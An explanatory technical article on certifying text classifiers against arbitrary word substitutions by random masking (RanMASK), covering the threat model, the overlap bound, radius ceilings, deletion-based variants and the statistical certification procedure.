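# Certifying text classifiers against arbitrary word substitutions by random masking

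## What is being guaranteed, and against whom

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into fixed classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or favourable and unfavourable reviews. Random masking is a way of building a classifier so that its owner can prove, for a particular text, that altering a few words cannot change the answer. The classifier makes many copies of the text, hides a large random share of the words in each, labels every copy and returns the most common label. Suppose an attacker alters three words of a forty-word message, and each copy shows only four words. About 72% of the possible copies then contain none of the altered words, so they get the same labels as they would have without the changes, whatever the attacker wrote.

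Ordinary classifiers need this kind of protection because very small edits can fool them. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, introduced RanMASK, the text version of the method, and gave the example "A worthwhile way to spend two hours". A sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT labels this sentence positive, but changing "spend" to "expend" switches the label to negative. So does changing "worthwhile" to "w0rthwhile", with a zero for the first "o".

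One response is to collect such edits, train the classifier on them and test it again. But a test only measures resistance to the attack programs used in it. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) reports that a BERT classifier's accuracy on IMDB film reviews fell from 91% on unaltered text, its clean accuracy, to 20.1% after one synonym-swapping program had edited the reviews. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) reports very different results for three attacks on a small neural classifier with a clean accuracy of 76.8%. Two older programs reduce its accuracy to 44.3% and 27.6%, and a new one reduces it to 5.8%, though the new one changes nearly twice as many words.

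Training on attacked texts seems to help mainly against attacks of the same kind. The BERT spam filter in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), trained on a few kinds of edit, handled unseen edits of the same family almost perfectly but did markedly worse on edits that worked by a different mechanism. There had already been many such disappointments in research on image classifiers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences, even though the inventors had tested them with attacks designed to break them.

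A tester also cannot try every variant of a sentence, since twenty words with fifty possible substitutes each give about 10<sup>34</sup> variants. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that a strong defence must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones within its threat model, the stated set of things an attacker may do. Establishing this takes a proof, because a record of survived attacks covers only the attacks that were tried. The proof holds only within the threat model, so the choice of threat model matters a good deal.

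### The attacker

The attacker may know everything about the classifier and its defence, and can replace up to d words of an h-word text, each with any string. The number d is the word budget. The text keeps its length, and the distance between the original and altered versions is the number of positions at which they differ, called the Hamming distance. For example, "I really like the movie" and "I truly like this movie" differ at positions two and four, so the distance is two.

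Under this count, replacing a word with a synonym, a misspelling or a string of gibberish is one change, and so is making five typos in the same word. Inserting or deleting a word falls outside the threat model, because adding a single "Well" at the front shifts every later word by one place, and comparing the texts position by position no longer makes sense. *CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same attacker for large language models but counts tokens, the pieces of words that such models read. A misspelling that breaks a word into more tokens changes the text's length in tokens, so a guarantee stated in tokens does not cover it.

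Zeng and colleagues also require the altered text to keep its meaning for a human reader, since otherwise the classifier would be right to change its answer. The guarantee does not use that condition, so it covers every replacement within the budget, including ones that reverse the meaning. If a classifier's "positive" answer on "I really like the movie" is certified against one changed word, the classifier must still answer "positive" when someone changes "like" to "hate". The proof guarantees only that the answer stays the same. The unchanged answer is nearly always correct for a long news report, but it may not be for a five-word opinion.

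Earlier guarantees for text assumed a much more restricted attacker. Ye and colleagues fix a synonym table in advance, made of words that lie close together in a standard numerical map of word meanings, and prove that no combination of swaps from the table can change the classifier's answer, even if every word is replaced at once. With BERT, they could certify 87.35% of the IMDB reviews against such swaps. But the proof doesn't cover substitutes outside the table. The table might pair "spend" with "expend", but it is unlikely to include a misspelling such as "w0rthwhile".

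An attacker does not have to use the defender's substitution table. Zeng and colleagues cite one attack program that draws on up to fifty neighbours per word, another that uses a language model to propose replacements that fit the sentence, and others that misspell words. New papers still offer guarantees tied to a table. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) certify against swaps among each word's nearest neighbours, though they note that many certified defences assume access to the attacker's synonym set, which is often unrealistic.

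Random masking, by contrast, allows only a few words to change but places no limit on what replaces them. Percentages certified against a synonym table therefore shouldn't be ranked alongside percentages certified against d arbitrary word substitutions. The synonym table is more useful when the defender can be sure which words the attacker will use, but someone running a spam filter rarely can.

### Two classifiers and a vote

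The base classifier is an ordinary model that labels one masked copy of a text. The smoothed classifier labels a text with the class the base classifier most often gives to masked copies of that text. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier. The base classifier may be as easy to fool as any other, and the proof assumes nothing about how it works internally.

To make a copy, the system keeps the words at k of the h positions, with every set of k positions equally likely to be chosen. It replaces each of the other words with [MASK], a special token that marks a hidden word. The masking rate ρ is the share of words hidden, so k is about (1 − ρ)h.

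A model trained only on complete sentences would probably do badly on these masked copies. BERT and its relative RoBERTa are better suited to them, because their developers trained them to predict words hidden behind the same mask token. Zeng and colleagues therefore build on these models and train the base classifier further on masked texts from the target task.

The probability that the base classifier gives class c to a random masked copy of a text x is the vote share of c:

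p<sub>c</sub>(x) = Pr[ the base classifier answers c when only the k randomly chosen words of x are showing ]

The smoothed classifier returns the class with the most votes. Zeng and colleagues illustrate this with the altered sentence from above, "I truly like this movie", using five copies that each show three of its words and a base classifier with three possible answers.

| Positions showing | Masked copy | Answer of the base classifier |
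|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5 | I [MASK] like [MASK] movie | positive |
| 1, 2, 4 | I truly [MASK] this [MASK] | negative |
| 2, 3, 5 | [MASK] truly like [MASK] movie | positive |
| 1, 4, 5 | I [MASK] [MASK] this movie | neutral |
| 2, 3, 4 | [MASK] truly like this [MASK] | positive |

Three of the five votes are for "positive", one is for "negative" and one is for "neutral", so the smoothed classifier outputs "positive". As one might expect, the two wrong votes come from the two copies that hide "like".

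In the example, 3/5 is an estimate of the vote share, because it comes from a sample of half of the ten ways to choose three positions out of five. A text of realistic length has far too many possible copies to check them all, so the system has to use a sample and allow for sampling error. Every guarantee of this kind therefore comes with a stated confidence, typically 95% or more.

The example also illustrates the vote without establishing a guarantee. The attacker changed words two and four, and of the ten possible copies, only the first in the table hides both. The other nine each show at least one changed word, and without knowing more about the base classifier, we cannot tell how other substitutions might have changed its predictions on them. A proof needs most copies to be free of the attacker's words, which requires longer texts or heavier masking than in this example.

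When a proof succeeds, it gives a certified radius, the largest word budget for which the classifier's answer on a given text provably stays the same. This radius varies from text to text, so researchers often summarize a test set by its median certified radius, the largest radius that at least half of the texts reach, counting misclassified texts as failures. If two of five texts are misclassified and the other three have radii of 1, 2 and 3, the median is 1.

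A certified radius is a lower bound, and the classifier's true resistance may be well above it. A successful attack sets an upper limit on that resistance, so the two figures give a range. On MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, proved a median radius of 8 pixels for a system that showed its base classifier 45 of 784 pixels. The attack they ran against it needed a median of 31 pixels to succeed. These results leave open whether a better attack could succeed with 20.

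### From added noise to hidden words

Randomized smoothing is the general scheme of classifying many randomly disturbed copies of an input and deriving a guarantee from the vote. It was first developed for images. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed it as a provable defence, and Li and colleagues strengthened the guarantee. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then proved the best possible bound for Gaussian noise added to every pixel. The attacker in that paper may change the whole picture slightly, and the bound limits the total size of the change.

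Adding noise does not carry over well to words, since there is no way to add a little noise to a word such as "worthwhile". Levine and Feizi changed both the attacker and the defence. Their attacker may alter a limited number of pixels by any amount, and their system deletes ("ablates") pixels at random instead of adding noise. This is the attacker described above, with pixels in place of words. Zeng, Zheng and colleagues applied the idea to text in a preprint of May 2021, and the journal version followed in June 2023. Since then, *RobustMask* (2025) has applied random masking to search ranking, and *SMSR* (2026) has adapted the same argument to the stored memory of AI agents. Wang and colleagues use RanMASK as one of the two certifiers they build on.

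Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, derived a guarantee against the same sort of attacker by randomly replacing values instead of deleting them. Each pixel keeps its value with a fixed probability and otherwise takes some other value at random. Levine and Feizi compared the results of the two methods. On MNIST, the median certified radius was 8 pixels with deletion and 4 with replacement. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it was 16 pixels with deletion and 1 with replacement.

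The two sets of results are not quite comparable, though the differences mostly favour replacement. Lee and colleagues reduced the MNIST digits to pure black and white, so an attacker can change a pixel in only one way. On ImageNet they counted a pixel's red, green and blue values separately, so their 1 means one colour value, while Levine and Feizi's 16 means 16 whole pixels. They also used more samples and a stricter confidence level. Levine and Feizi repeated their own certification with those settings and got the same medians.

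Deletion preserves more information than random replacement because it shows the base classifier which values are missing. After replacement, most of the values in the picture may be false, and the classifier cannot tell which. After deletion, it receives fewer values, but all of them are correct except any the attacker has changed. Levine and Feizi calculated the difference for ImageNet-sized pictures, which have 150,528 colour values of 8 bits each. They fixed the vote share at 59.6% and worked out how many values each scheme could leave intact while still certifying the result against one changed value. Replacement could keep 10% of the values on average, and deletion slightly fewer, at most 14,521. Yet a copy with deletions carried 116,168 bits of information about the original, while a copy with replacements carried only about 50,590. The calculation treats all possible pictures as equally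 likely, which real photographs are not, so the ratio is an illustration.

A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. It used the data set's average grey, instead of a separate code, to mark deleted pixels. The median radius fell only from 8 to 7 on MNIST and stayed at 7 on CIFAR-10, another image collection. Average grey is uncommon in these pictures, so the model could still tell which pixels were missing.

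The case against replacement is, if anything, stronger for text, because a random word brings its own meaning. Replacing "worthwhile" with "dreadful" gives the classifier false evidence, while replacing it with [MASK] only removes evidence. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a smoothed classifier for combined text and images fell from 100% to 75.7% when random tokens replaced 10% of the text, to 32.4% at 25%, and to 3.8% at 50%. Those tests did not include masking for comparison, but accuracies this low would be unusable for a method that has to disturb most of the words in every copy.

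## Why hiding words limits what any substitution can do

The guarantee rests on a counting argument that Levine and Feizi proved for pixels and that applies unchanged to words. The argument limits how much the vote share of any class can differ between an original text x and an altered text x′ of the same length.

### Which votes an attacker can change

Suppose an attacker changes "spend" to "expend" in "A worthwhile way to spend two hours", and the system shows the same two of the seven word positions in both versions, masking the rest. If it shows positions two and three, both masked copies contain only "worthwhile" and "way", so they are identical and the base classifier gives them the same answer. If it shows positions two and five, one copy contains "spend" and the other "expend", so the answers may differ. The proof assumes the worst case for such copies, in which the attacker can get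 any answer from them.

The general argument splits each vote share in the same way. Let a be the probability that a random copy shows no changed position and receives answer c. This number is the same for both texts. Let b be the probability that a copy of x shows at least one changed position and receives answer c, and let b′ be the same probability for x′. Then

p<sub>c</sub>(x) = a + b and p<sub>c</sub>(x′) = a + b′

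Both b and b′ lie between zero and the overlap probability Δ, the chance that a random copy shows at least one changed position. They can therefore differ by at most Δ, which gives the bound

|p<sub>c</sub>(x′) − p<sub>c</sub>(x)| ≤ Δ

To find Δ, write C(h, k) for the number of ways to choose k positions out of h. A copy that avoids all d changed positions must take its k positions from the other h − d, and there are C(h − d, k) ways to do that. Since every choice is equally likely,

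Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

In the seven-word example, there are 21 ways to show two words, and 15 of them leave out position five. Δ is therefore 6/21, or about 0.286, so an attacker who changes one word of this sentence can move the vote share of "positive" by at most that much. If the attacker changes fewer words than the budget allows, the limit is lower.

The formula uses only the number of changed words, not which words they are. Replacing "worthwhile" would probably change more of the actual votes than replacing "to", but the bound is the same for both.

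In practice, the system receives only one of the two texts and draws its own random positions. Only the proof pairs the copies, and this works because a vote share is an average over all possible choices of positions.

The pairing depends on three conditions. The system has to choose positions independently of the words, or an attacker could influence which words remain visible. Each hidden word must also leave exactly one [MASK], however many pieces the language model would have split it into. Otherwise the number of masks would depend on the hidden word, and two copies that should be identical would differ. Finally, the base classifier has to give the same answer whenever it receives the same copy.

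### Two tests for a certificate

If class c has vote share p on the original text, it keeps a share of at least p − Δ after any attack within the budget. A class with more than half the votes must win, so the simplest test is

p − Δ > 1/2

The table applies this test to a text of 43 words, the average length in AGNEWS, a collection of short news items that Zeng and colleagues used. Each copy shows four of the words, a masking rate of roughly 90%, so there are 123,410 possible copies.

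| Words changed (d) | Copies showing none of them | Δ | Vote share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111,930 | 0.093 | above 0.593 |
| 2 | 101,270 | 0.179 | above 0.679 |
| 3 | 91,390 | 0.259 | above 0.759 |
| 4 | 82,251 | 0.334 | above 0.834 |
| 5 | 73,815 | 0.402 | above 0.902 |
| 6 | 66,045 | 0.465 | above 0.965 |
| 7 | 58,905 | 0.523 | impossible |

If "sports" receives 85% of the votes on such a text, the system can certify the answer against four changed words but not five. Each changed word adds less to Δ than the one before, because some of the copies that show it already show another changed word. The first adds 0.093 and the seventh adds 0.058.

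This test is stricter than it needs to be when there are more than two classes, since a class can win with less than half the votes. The alternative compares the leading class with the runner-up. An attack can take at most Δ from the leader and give at most Δ to the runner-up, so the answer is safe if

p<sub>leader</sub> − Δ > p<sub>runner-up</sub> + Δ

In other words, the lead must exceed 2Δ. Suppose the four AGNEWS topics receive 60%, 14%, 13% and 13% of the votes. The first test certifies one changed word, because 0.60 − 0.093 is just above one half. The second certifies two, because the lead of 0.46 exceeds 2 × 0.179. With two classes, the tests are equivalent.

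The second test is less precise because it needs more estimates to hold at once. Vote shares are estimated from a sample of copies. The first test needs a safe lower estimate for only one class, while the second also needs safe upper estimates for all the others. One way to ensure that they all hold is to divide the permitted error equally among the classes, so that a 5% risk of a wrong certificate becomes 1.25% for each of four classes. The smaller permitted error widens the safety margin around each estimate. Levine and Feizi warn that this loss of precision can be considerable when there are many classes, and they used the first test in their own experiments.

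*Almost Tight L0-Norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches on images, drawing 100,000 samples per image. The second test did better despite its wider margins. It raised the share of CIFAR-10 images that the system classified correctly and certified against one changed pixel from 70.4% to 74.6%. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the share rose from 60.2% to 63.4%. The wider margins are more likely to outweigh this gain when a system can draw only a few thousand samples.

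### The ceiling on the radius

Neither test can succeed once Δ reaches one half. A vote share cannot exceed 1, so p − Δ is then at most one half, and a lead cannot exceed 1 either. In the table, the system cannot certify seven changed words even if the base classifier labels every copy of the original text correctly. More than half of the copies show at least one of the seven words, and the proof does not rule out that the attacker changes the label of every such copy.

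For long texts there is a simple approximation. The system hides each changed word with probability ρ, and in a long text the fate of one word hardly affects that of another. The share of copies showing none of d changed words is then close to ρ<sup>d</sup>, so the ceiling is the largest d for which

ρ<sup>d</sup> > 1/2

At 80% masking the ceiling is three words, since 0.8<sup>3</sup> is 0.512 and 0.8<sup>4</sup> is 0.410. It rises to six words at 90% and thirteen at 95%. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) gives the same limit for classifiers that work on networks of linked nodes. There, the attacker controls some of the nodes, and the system masks each node independently.

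For a given masking rate, the maximum number of word substitutions that can be certified is the same whatever the length of the text. At 90% masking, the limit is six words for both a 400-word article and a 4,000-word article. Certifying more words in the longer article requires masking a larger share of it, which is often feasible because a long text can lose more words and still be classified.

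Short texts have lower ceilings than the approximation suggests. The system can certify at most five substitutions in a twenty-word text with two words showing, and at most four in a ten-word text with one word showing. When each copy shows a single word, Δ is d/h, so the system can never certify changes to half of the words or more. Zeng and colleagues point out that a two-word text cannot be certified at all. For a three-word text with one word showing, they calculate that the vote share would have to be above 0.83. Only three copies of that text are possible, so in effect all three have to receive the same answer.

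The ceiling can also be used to check published figures. Zeng and colleagues list a median certified radius of 1 on AGNEWS at 40% masking. At that rate, a changed word is visible in 60% of the copies, so Δ is 0.6 for one word and the true radius has to be zero, with or without the correction factor that RanMASK adds to the bound. The error probably comes from their certification procedure, which, as printed, returns the first word budget that fails the test instead of the last one that passes, so a radius of 0 is reported as 1.

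### None of the changed words, or not all of them

Zeng and colleagues give a different intuition for their method, which they present as a departure from Levine and Feizi. They argue that if the system hides enough words, a masked copy is very unlikely to show all of the changed words, and that showing only some of them is often not enough to fool the classifier.

Copies that show every changed word are much rarer than copies that show at least one. If a text has 43 words, each copy shows four, and two words are changed, only 0.7% of the copies show both changed words, but 17.9% show at least one. With five changed words, 40.2% of the copies show at least one, and the proof cannot rely on any of those copies. No copy can show all five, because each shows only four words, so if hiding just one changed word were enough, the system would be immune to every attack on five or more words.

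The claim that a few surviving changes are often harmless rests on observations of particular attacks. In preliminary experiments, Zeng and colleagues found that hiding a few words of an adversarial text often restored the correct answer. This is plausible for the usual attack programs, which change one word at a time and stop as soon as the label flips. Their texts tend to be barely misclassified, so undoing any one change may be enough to restore the correct label. An attacker who knows about the masking could instead look for replacements that each mislead the classifier on their own, as "expend" did to an ordinary BERT classifier in the earlier example. When the attacker changes only one word, the two conditions are the same, and the informal argument adds nothing.

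The difference matters at low masking rates. Zeng and colleagues hid 30% of the words in their attack tests on SST2, a set of short film-review sentences. They estimated that a copy then has about a one-half chance of containing all of the changed words. At that rate, a single changed word appears in 70% of the copies, so the proof certifies nothing.

The informal argument could become part of a proof if someone showed that a given base classifier changes its answer only when several altered words are visible. The present proof uses no such facts about the classifier's inner workings.

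### How much room is left in the bound

Jia and colleagues proved that, when only the vote shares are known about the base classifier, assuming that the attacker controls the vote on every copy that contains a changed word makes the certified radius almost no smaller than it could be. For any radius that the leader-against-runner-up test gives, they construct a base classifier with the same vote shares for which the answer changes, or ends in a tie, when the attacker alters one more element.

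The construction sorts the masked copies into three groups. Copies in the first group show at least one word that the attacker replaced, so they can come only from the original text. Copies in the second show at least one replacement, so they can come only from the altered text. Copies in the third show only unchanged words and can come from either text. The worst possible classifier gives the leading class to every copy in the first group and the runner-up class to every copy in the second.

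In the same 43-word text, with two classes that have 85% and 15% of the votes, an attacker changes five words. At least one of the five original words is visible in 40.2% of the copies, and in the worst case the classifier assigns all of these copies to the leader. The attack replaces them with copies that all go to the runner-up, so the leader falls to 44.8% and the runner-up wins with 55.2%. The vote shares on the original text don't distinguish this classifier from a robust one.

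Such a classifier is artificial, but a real one may come fairly close. A sentiment classifier that relies on a handful of opinion words would be right when one of them is visible and wrong when its opposite is visible. News topics usually depend on more words, so a topic classifier is probably further from the worst case.

Jia and colleagues found a small improvement. A vote share is always a whole number of copies divided by C(h, k), so an estimate that falls between two possible values can be rounded in the defender's favour. For the 43-word text, the possible values are about 0.000008 apart, so rounding is irrelevant, and its effect was also negligible in their image experiments. Rounding can matter for a three-word text with one word showing, where the only possible vote shares are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If sampling shows that the share is at least 0.70, it must be 1, and the text passes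 a test that it would otherwise fail. But classifying all three copies would be easier than sampling.

They also studied a weaker guarantee, that a class stays among the top few answers, and proved that their radius for it is at most one less than the best possible. On CIFAR-10 with five changed pixels, they could certify the correct class as the top answer for 63.6% of images and as one of the top three for 78.0%.

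Any larger improvement has to come from knowing more about the base classifier. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt et al., 2023) describes the general problem as a search for the least robust classifier among all those with the observed vote share. Extra knowledge rules out some of these classifiers, and the least robust one left may be more robust than before.

In the work on networks of linked nodes, for example, the models pass information from node to node along the links for a fixed number of steps. Scholten and colleagues therefore remove links at random as well as masking nodes, and they count a changed node as harmful only if its information can still reach the node being classified. If the system masks half of the nodes and removes half of the links, information from a changed node two links away, with only one path to the target, can reach it in 12.5% of the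 copies. With masking alone, the proof would have to allow for 50%. The same approach isn't available for BERT, because every unmasked word can influence the answer directly.

One could also record which positions were unmasked when the base classifier gave each answer. RanMASK's correction factor is an attempt to use this kind of information.

### Deleting words instead of masking them

A method closely related to masking deletes words instead of hiding them, so the base classifier sees a shorter text. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) developed this method in *RS-Del* for detecting malicious software, where the sequences are made of bytes instead of words. Their system deletes each element independently with probability ρ, so d substitutions can lower a vote share by at most 1 − ρ<sup>d</sup>.

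In an appendix they prove that this bound is at least as tight as the one for masking, given the same rate and the same vote share. This is because masking hides a fixed number of words, so each changed word that is hidden makes the next one slightly less likely to be hidden. In the 43-word text, the system hides 39 words, so the first changed word is hidden with probability 39/43, or 0.907. If it is hidden, 38 hidden places remain for the other 42 words, and the probability for the second changed word is 0.905. If the first six are all hidden, the probability for the seventh is 0.892. With independent deletion, the probability stays at 0.907 for every word.

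The gap between the two bounds grows slowly with the number of changed words. The bounds are equal for one changed word, and for seven, Δ is 0.495 with deletion and 0.523 with masking. Deletion could therefore certify a prediction against seven changed words, but only if the winning class had more than 99.5% of the votes.

This advantage comes from treating each word independently, not from closing the gaps. Scholten and colleagues obtain the same formula, 1 − ρ<sup>d</sup>, by masking nodes independently. A text classifier could mask words independently too, but the number of visible words would then vary from copy to copy. If each word had a 90% chance of being masked, about 35% of the copies of a ten-word text would show no words.

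The comparison also assumes equal vote shares, which two different systems will rarely have. Masking preserves the distances between the remaining words, which the base classifier can use, while deletion removes that information. But a model may work better on a short text than on one that consists mostly of masks.

The malware results show that the ceiling can limit certified radii in practice. At deletion rates of 90%, 95%, 97% and 99%, Huang and colleagues report median certified radii of 6, 13, 22 and 68 bytes on one of their two datasets. These medians are exactly the ceilings for those rates, so at least half of the files must have had nearly unanimous votes, from about 97% at the lowest rate to more than 99% at the highest. Only a higher deletion rate, not a better base classifier, could have raised these medians.

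### Inserted and deleted words

The proof compares texts of equal length, and researchers differ on what happens when the attacker inserts a word. Zeng and colleagues write that RanMASK can still give a guarantee if a special token such as [BLANK] is added to the original text wherever the attacker inserted a word. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) adapts the deletion method to text and states that a single inserted word would void any certificate based on substitutions.

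The proof relies on finding identical masked copies of the original and attacked texts. Masking keeps one place for every word, so copies of a five-word text have five places and copies of a six-word text have six. If the attacker turns "I really like the movie" into "Well I really like the movie", no copy of one text can be identical to a copy of the other. Hiding the inserted word doesn't help, since it leaves an extra [MASK] behind. No part of the vote is then provably safe from the attacker, so Δ is effectively 1 and the bound is useless. A base classifier could in principle answer "positive" to everything with five places and "negative" to everything with six. Huang and colleagues are therefore right about the certificate, although the classifier's actual answer may well stay the same after the insertion.

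Adding a blank makes the two texts equal in length again. "[BLANK] I really like the movie" and "Well I really like the movie" differ in one position, so the proof applies to them. But the proof only limits how far the votes on the altered text can move from the votes on the padded text, and the system counted votes on the original, which has no blank. The proof doesn't connect the votes on the original to the votes on the padded text. The base classifier may never have seen a [BLANK] in training, so it could classify the padded text quite differently.

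The suggestion can be repaired, but the repair requires many more votes. The defender doesn't know where the attacker will insert a word, so the system would have to run a separate vote on every padded version of the text and certify the same answer for each. A 43-word text has 44 places for one inserted word, which is manageable. Three inserted words produce 15,180 padded versions, and the permitted error has to be divided among all of them.

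Zeng and colleagues say that RanMASK offers no guarantee against deleted words, because the defender cannot know which words are missing or how many. That is true if the defender has only the altered text, but a defender who has the original can list the possible deletions, since there are no replacement words to consider. Removing one word from a 43-word text gives at most 43 shorter texts, and the smoothed classifier can label them all. Removing three gives up to 12,341. This exhaustive check does not use the masking bound.

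The deletion method avoids the problem because it leaves no gaps where words were removed. When the system deletes the inserted "Well", the remaining text has the same distribution as a random copy of the original. This happens with probability ρ, so the vote share of a class after one insertion is at least ρp, where p is its share on the original text. At a 90% deletion rate, a share of 0.85 can fall to 0.833 if the attacker deletes a word, 0.765 if the attacker inserts one, and 0.75 if the attacker replaces one. Huang and colleagues prove that replacements are the worst case in general, so a deletion system certified against d replaced words is also certified against any mixture of d insertions, deletions and replacements.

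## Computing the certified radius of one text

Both tests for a certificate compare vote shares with the overlap probability Δ. Δ comes from a formula, but the system has to estimate the vote shares from a sample of masked copies. Cohen and colleagues designed a procedure for doing this with noisy images, and Levine and Feizi adopted it for images with deleted pixels. For masked words, the procedure works as follows under the simpler test, which requires the leading class to keep more than half of the votes.

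1. Count the words in the text, h, and calculate how many to show, k, by rounding (1 − ρ)h to the nearest whole number.
2. Draw a first batch of masked copies, classify them and pick the class with the most votes. Then discard these votes.
3. Draw a fresh, larger batch and count the votes for the class picked in step 2.
4. From this count, calculate a lower bound on the true vote share of that class, at a chosen confidence such as 95%.
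5. If the lower bound is one half or less, abstain, which means returning no certificate.
6. Otherwise, calculate Δ for one changed word, then two, then three, and subtract it from the lower bound each time. The certified radius is the last number of words for which the result is still above one half. If one changed word already fails the test, the radius is 0.

In step 1, the program should always show at least one word, even when the text is very short. At 90% masking, a four-word text would otherwise show 0.4 words, which rounds to zero. Every copy would then consist only of masks, and no substitution could change the answer because the answer would not depend on the words.

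The version that Zeng and colleagues use for RanMASK also compares the class from step 2 with the correct label and returns "N/A" if they differ. This is useful for scoring a test set, but someone running a spam filter does not know the correct labels and has to use the steps above.

### The 43-word example

Suppose the first batch yields the label "sports" for the 43-word news item with four words showing, and 4,300 of the 5,000 copies in the second batch also receive this label. The observed share is 0.86, but the true share over all 123,410 possible copies may be somewhat lower.

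The usual way to allow for this is the Clopper–Pearson method, which dates from 1934. It finds the true share at which a count this high would occur exactly 5% of the time:

Pr[ at least 4,300 votes out of 5,000, if the true share is p<sub>low</sub> ] = 0.05

The solution is p<sub>low</sub> ≈ 0.852. If the true share were any smaller, a count of 4,300 or more would have a probability below 5%. The method therefore gives too high a bound in at most 5% of runs, whatever the true share is. In Zeng and colleagues' notation, the bound is the 5% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters 4,300 and 701, which standard statistics packages can calculate. Cohen and colleagues explain how to calculate it with a common Python function that returns a two-sided interval, so the programmer has to enter twice the permitted error. Forgetting to double the error only makes the certificate more cautious.

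For four changed words, Δ is 0.334, which leaves 0.852 − 0.334 = 0.518, just above one half. For five, Δ is 0.402, which leaves 0.450, below one half. The certified radius is therefore 4, although RanMASK's correction factor would raise it to 5.

Testing several word budgets doesn't use up any confidence. Δ involves no sampling, so a single lower bound serves for all of them.

The next table shows what happens if "sports" receives 86% of the votes in a smaller or larger second batch.

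| Copies in the second batch | Votes for "sports" | Lower bound at 95% | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86 | 0.790 | 3 |
| 500 | 430 | 0.832 | 3 |
| 5,000 | 4,300 | 0.852 | 4 |
| 50,000 | 43,000 | 0.857 | 4 |

With 500 copies, the text narrowly misses a radius of 4, which needs a lower bound above 0.8335. About 600 copies would be enough. Going from 5,000 to 50,000 copies doesn't increase the radius, because a radius of 5 needs a vote share above 0.902. More copies bring the lower bound closer to the true share, but only a better base classifier or a different masking rate could raise the true share.

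At a stricter confidence level of 99.9%, the lower bound for 4,300 votes is about 0.844, and the radius is still 4. Cohen and colleagues similarly found that their results on photographs depended little on the confidence level.

If all n copies receive the same label, very few are needed to certify the highest possible radius on this text, which is 6. The lower bound on the label's share is then 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> at 95% confidence, which reaches the required 0.965 at n = 84. With Gaussian noise, the radius has no upper limit and keeps growing as the vote share approaches 1. Cohen and colleagues calculate that certifying a radius of four times the noise level takes about 100,000 copies at 99.9% confidence, even if every vote agrees.

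The textbook approximation computes the lower bound by subtracting a multiple of the estimated standard error from the observed share of votes. It fails when all votes agree, because the estimated error is then zero and the lower bound is exactly 1, even after ten copies. Clopper–Pearson gives a lower bound of 0.741 for ten unanimous votes.

For short texts, it may be better to classify every masked version than to sample. A 20-word text with five words masked has 15,504 versions. Zeng and colleagues put this number at 1,860,480 to justify sampling, but they count the same five words again for every order in which they could be chosen. At 80% masking, a 20-word text has 4,845 versions, and at 90% it has 190. Classifying all of them at either rate takes fewer model calls than RanMASK's second batch and gives the exact vote share, so the certificate is certain instead of 95% certain.

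### Why there are two batches

The system picks the class with the most votes in the first batch, and that class may lead partly by chance. If the system used the same votes to compute the lower bound, the bound could be too high.

Suppose two classes each have a true share of exactly one half. For a class fixed in advance, the lower bound wrongly exceeds one half in about 5% of runs. If the system instead picks the class with more votes and uses those same votes to bound its share, the error occurs whenever either class's bound exceeds one half, which happens in about 10% of runs.

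The damage occurs mostly in near-ties like this. When "sports" truly has 86% of a text's votes, practically every batch would pick "sports", so reusing the votes would make almost no difference. But the stated confidence has to hold for every text, and a separate first batch takes little compute. Cohen and colleagues used only 100 copies for it, since most of the votes usually go to one class. If the first batch picks the wrong class, the second will normally give a lower bound below one half, and the system abstains.

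Using a single batch is also valid if the system divides the permitted error among the four topics, as it can for the test against the runner-up. The lower bound for 4,300 votes then falls from 0.852 to 0.849.

### Abstaining from an answer

A deployed system also has to label texts, usually with fewer masked copies than it uses to certify them. It should also abstain from labeling when the vote is close. Cohen and colleagues' rule compares the two leading classes and returns the leader only if a fair coin would rarely produce a split at least as uneven. If 100 votes divide 60 to 40, the probability of such a split is 5.7%, so a system with a permitted error of 5% abstains. At 61 to 39, the probability is 3.5%, and the system returns the leading class.

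On ImageNet photographs, with a permitted error of 0.1%, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. It would have misclassified most of the images it abstained on with 100 copies anyway, so using 100 copies instead of 10,000 lowered accuracy only from 69% to 65%. The abstention rate also rises when the base classifier is given too little of the input. On handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi's system abstained on 0.45% of images with 45 pixels showing and 5.65% with five. RanMASK never abstains, because its prediction routine returns the class with the most votes, however small the lead.

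### What 95% confidence covers

The 95% confidence refers only to the random choice of masks, not to the share of attacks that fail. If the lower bound is correct, no attack within the certified radius can succeed. If the bound is too high, the certified radius may be too large, but probably not by much. In the 43-word example with 5,000 copies, a radius that was too large would almost certainly be off by only one word.

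The confidence applies to a single run. If someone certifies a text ten times and keeps the largest radius, there is up to a 40% chance that at least one of the ten lower bounds was too high. The same problem arises if a program checks the bound after every hundred copies and stops as soon as the test passes.

Over a whole test set, some certificates will probably be wrong. If 400 of 1,000 texts lack a certain radius, up to 20 of them may be certified for it by luck, on average. Cohen and colleagues derived a correction for this. Let S be the share of m texts that the procedure classifies correctly and certifies at some radius, and let α be the permitted error for each text. With 95% confidence, the share for which this is really true is at least

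(1 / (1 − α)) × ( S − α − √(2α(1 − α)L / m) − L / (3m) ), where L = ln 20 ≈ 3.0

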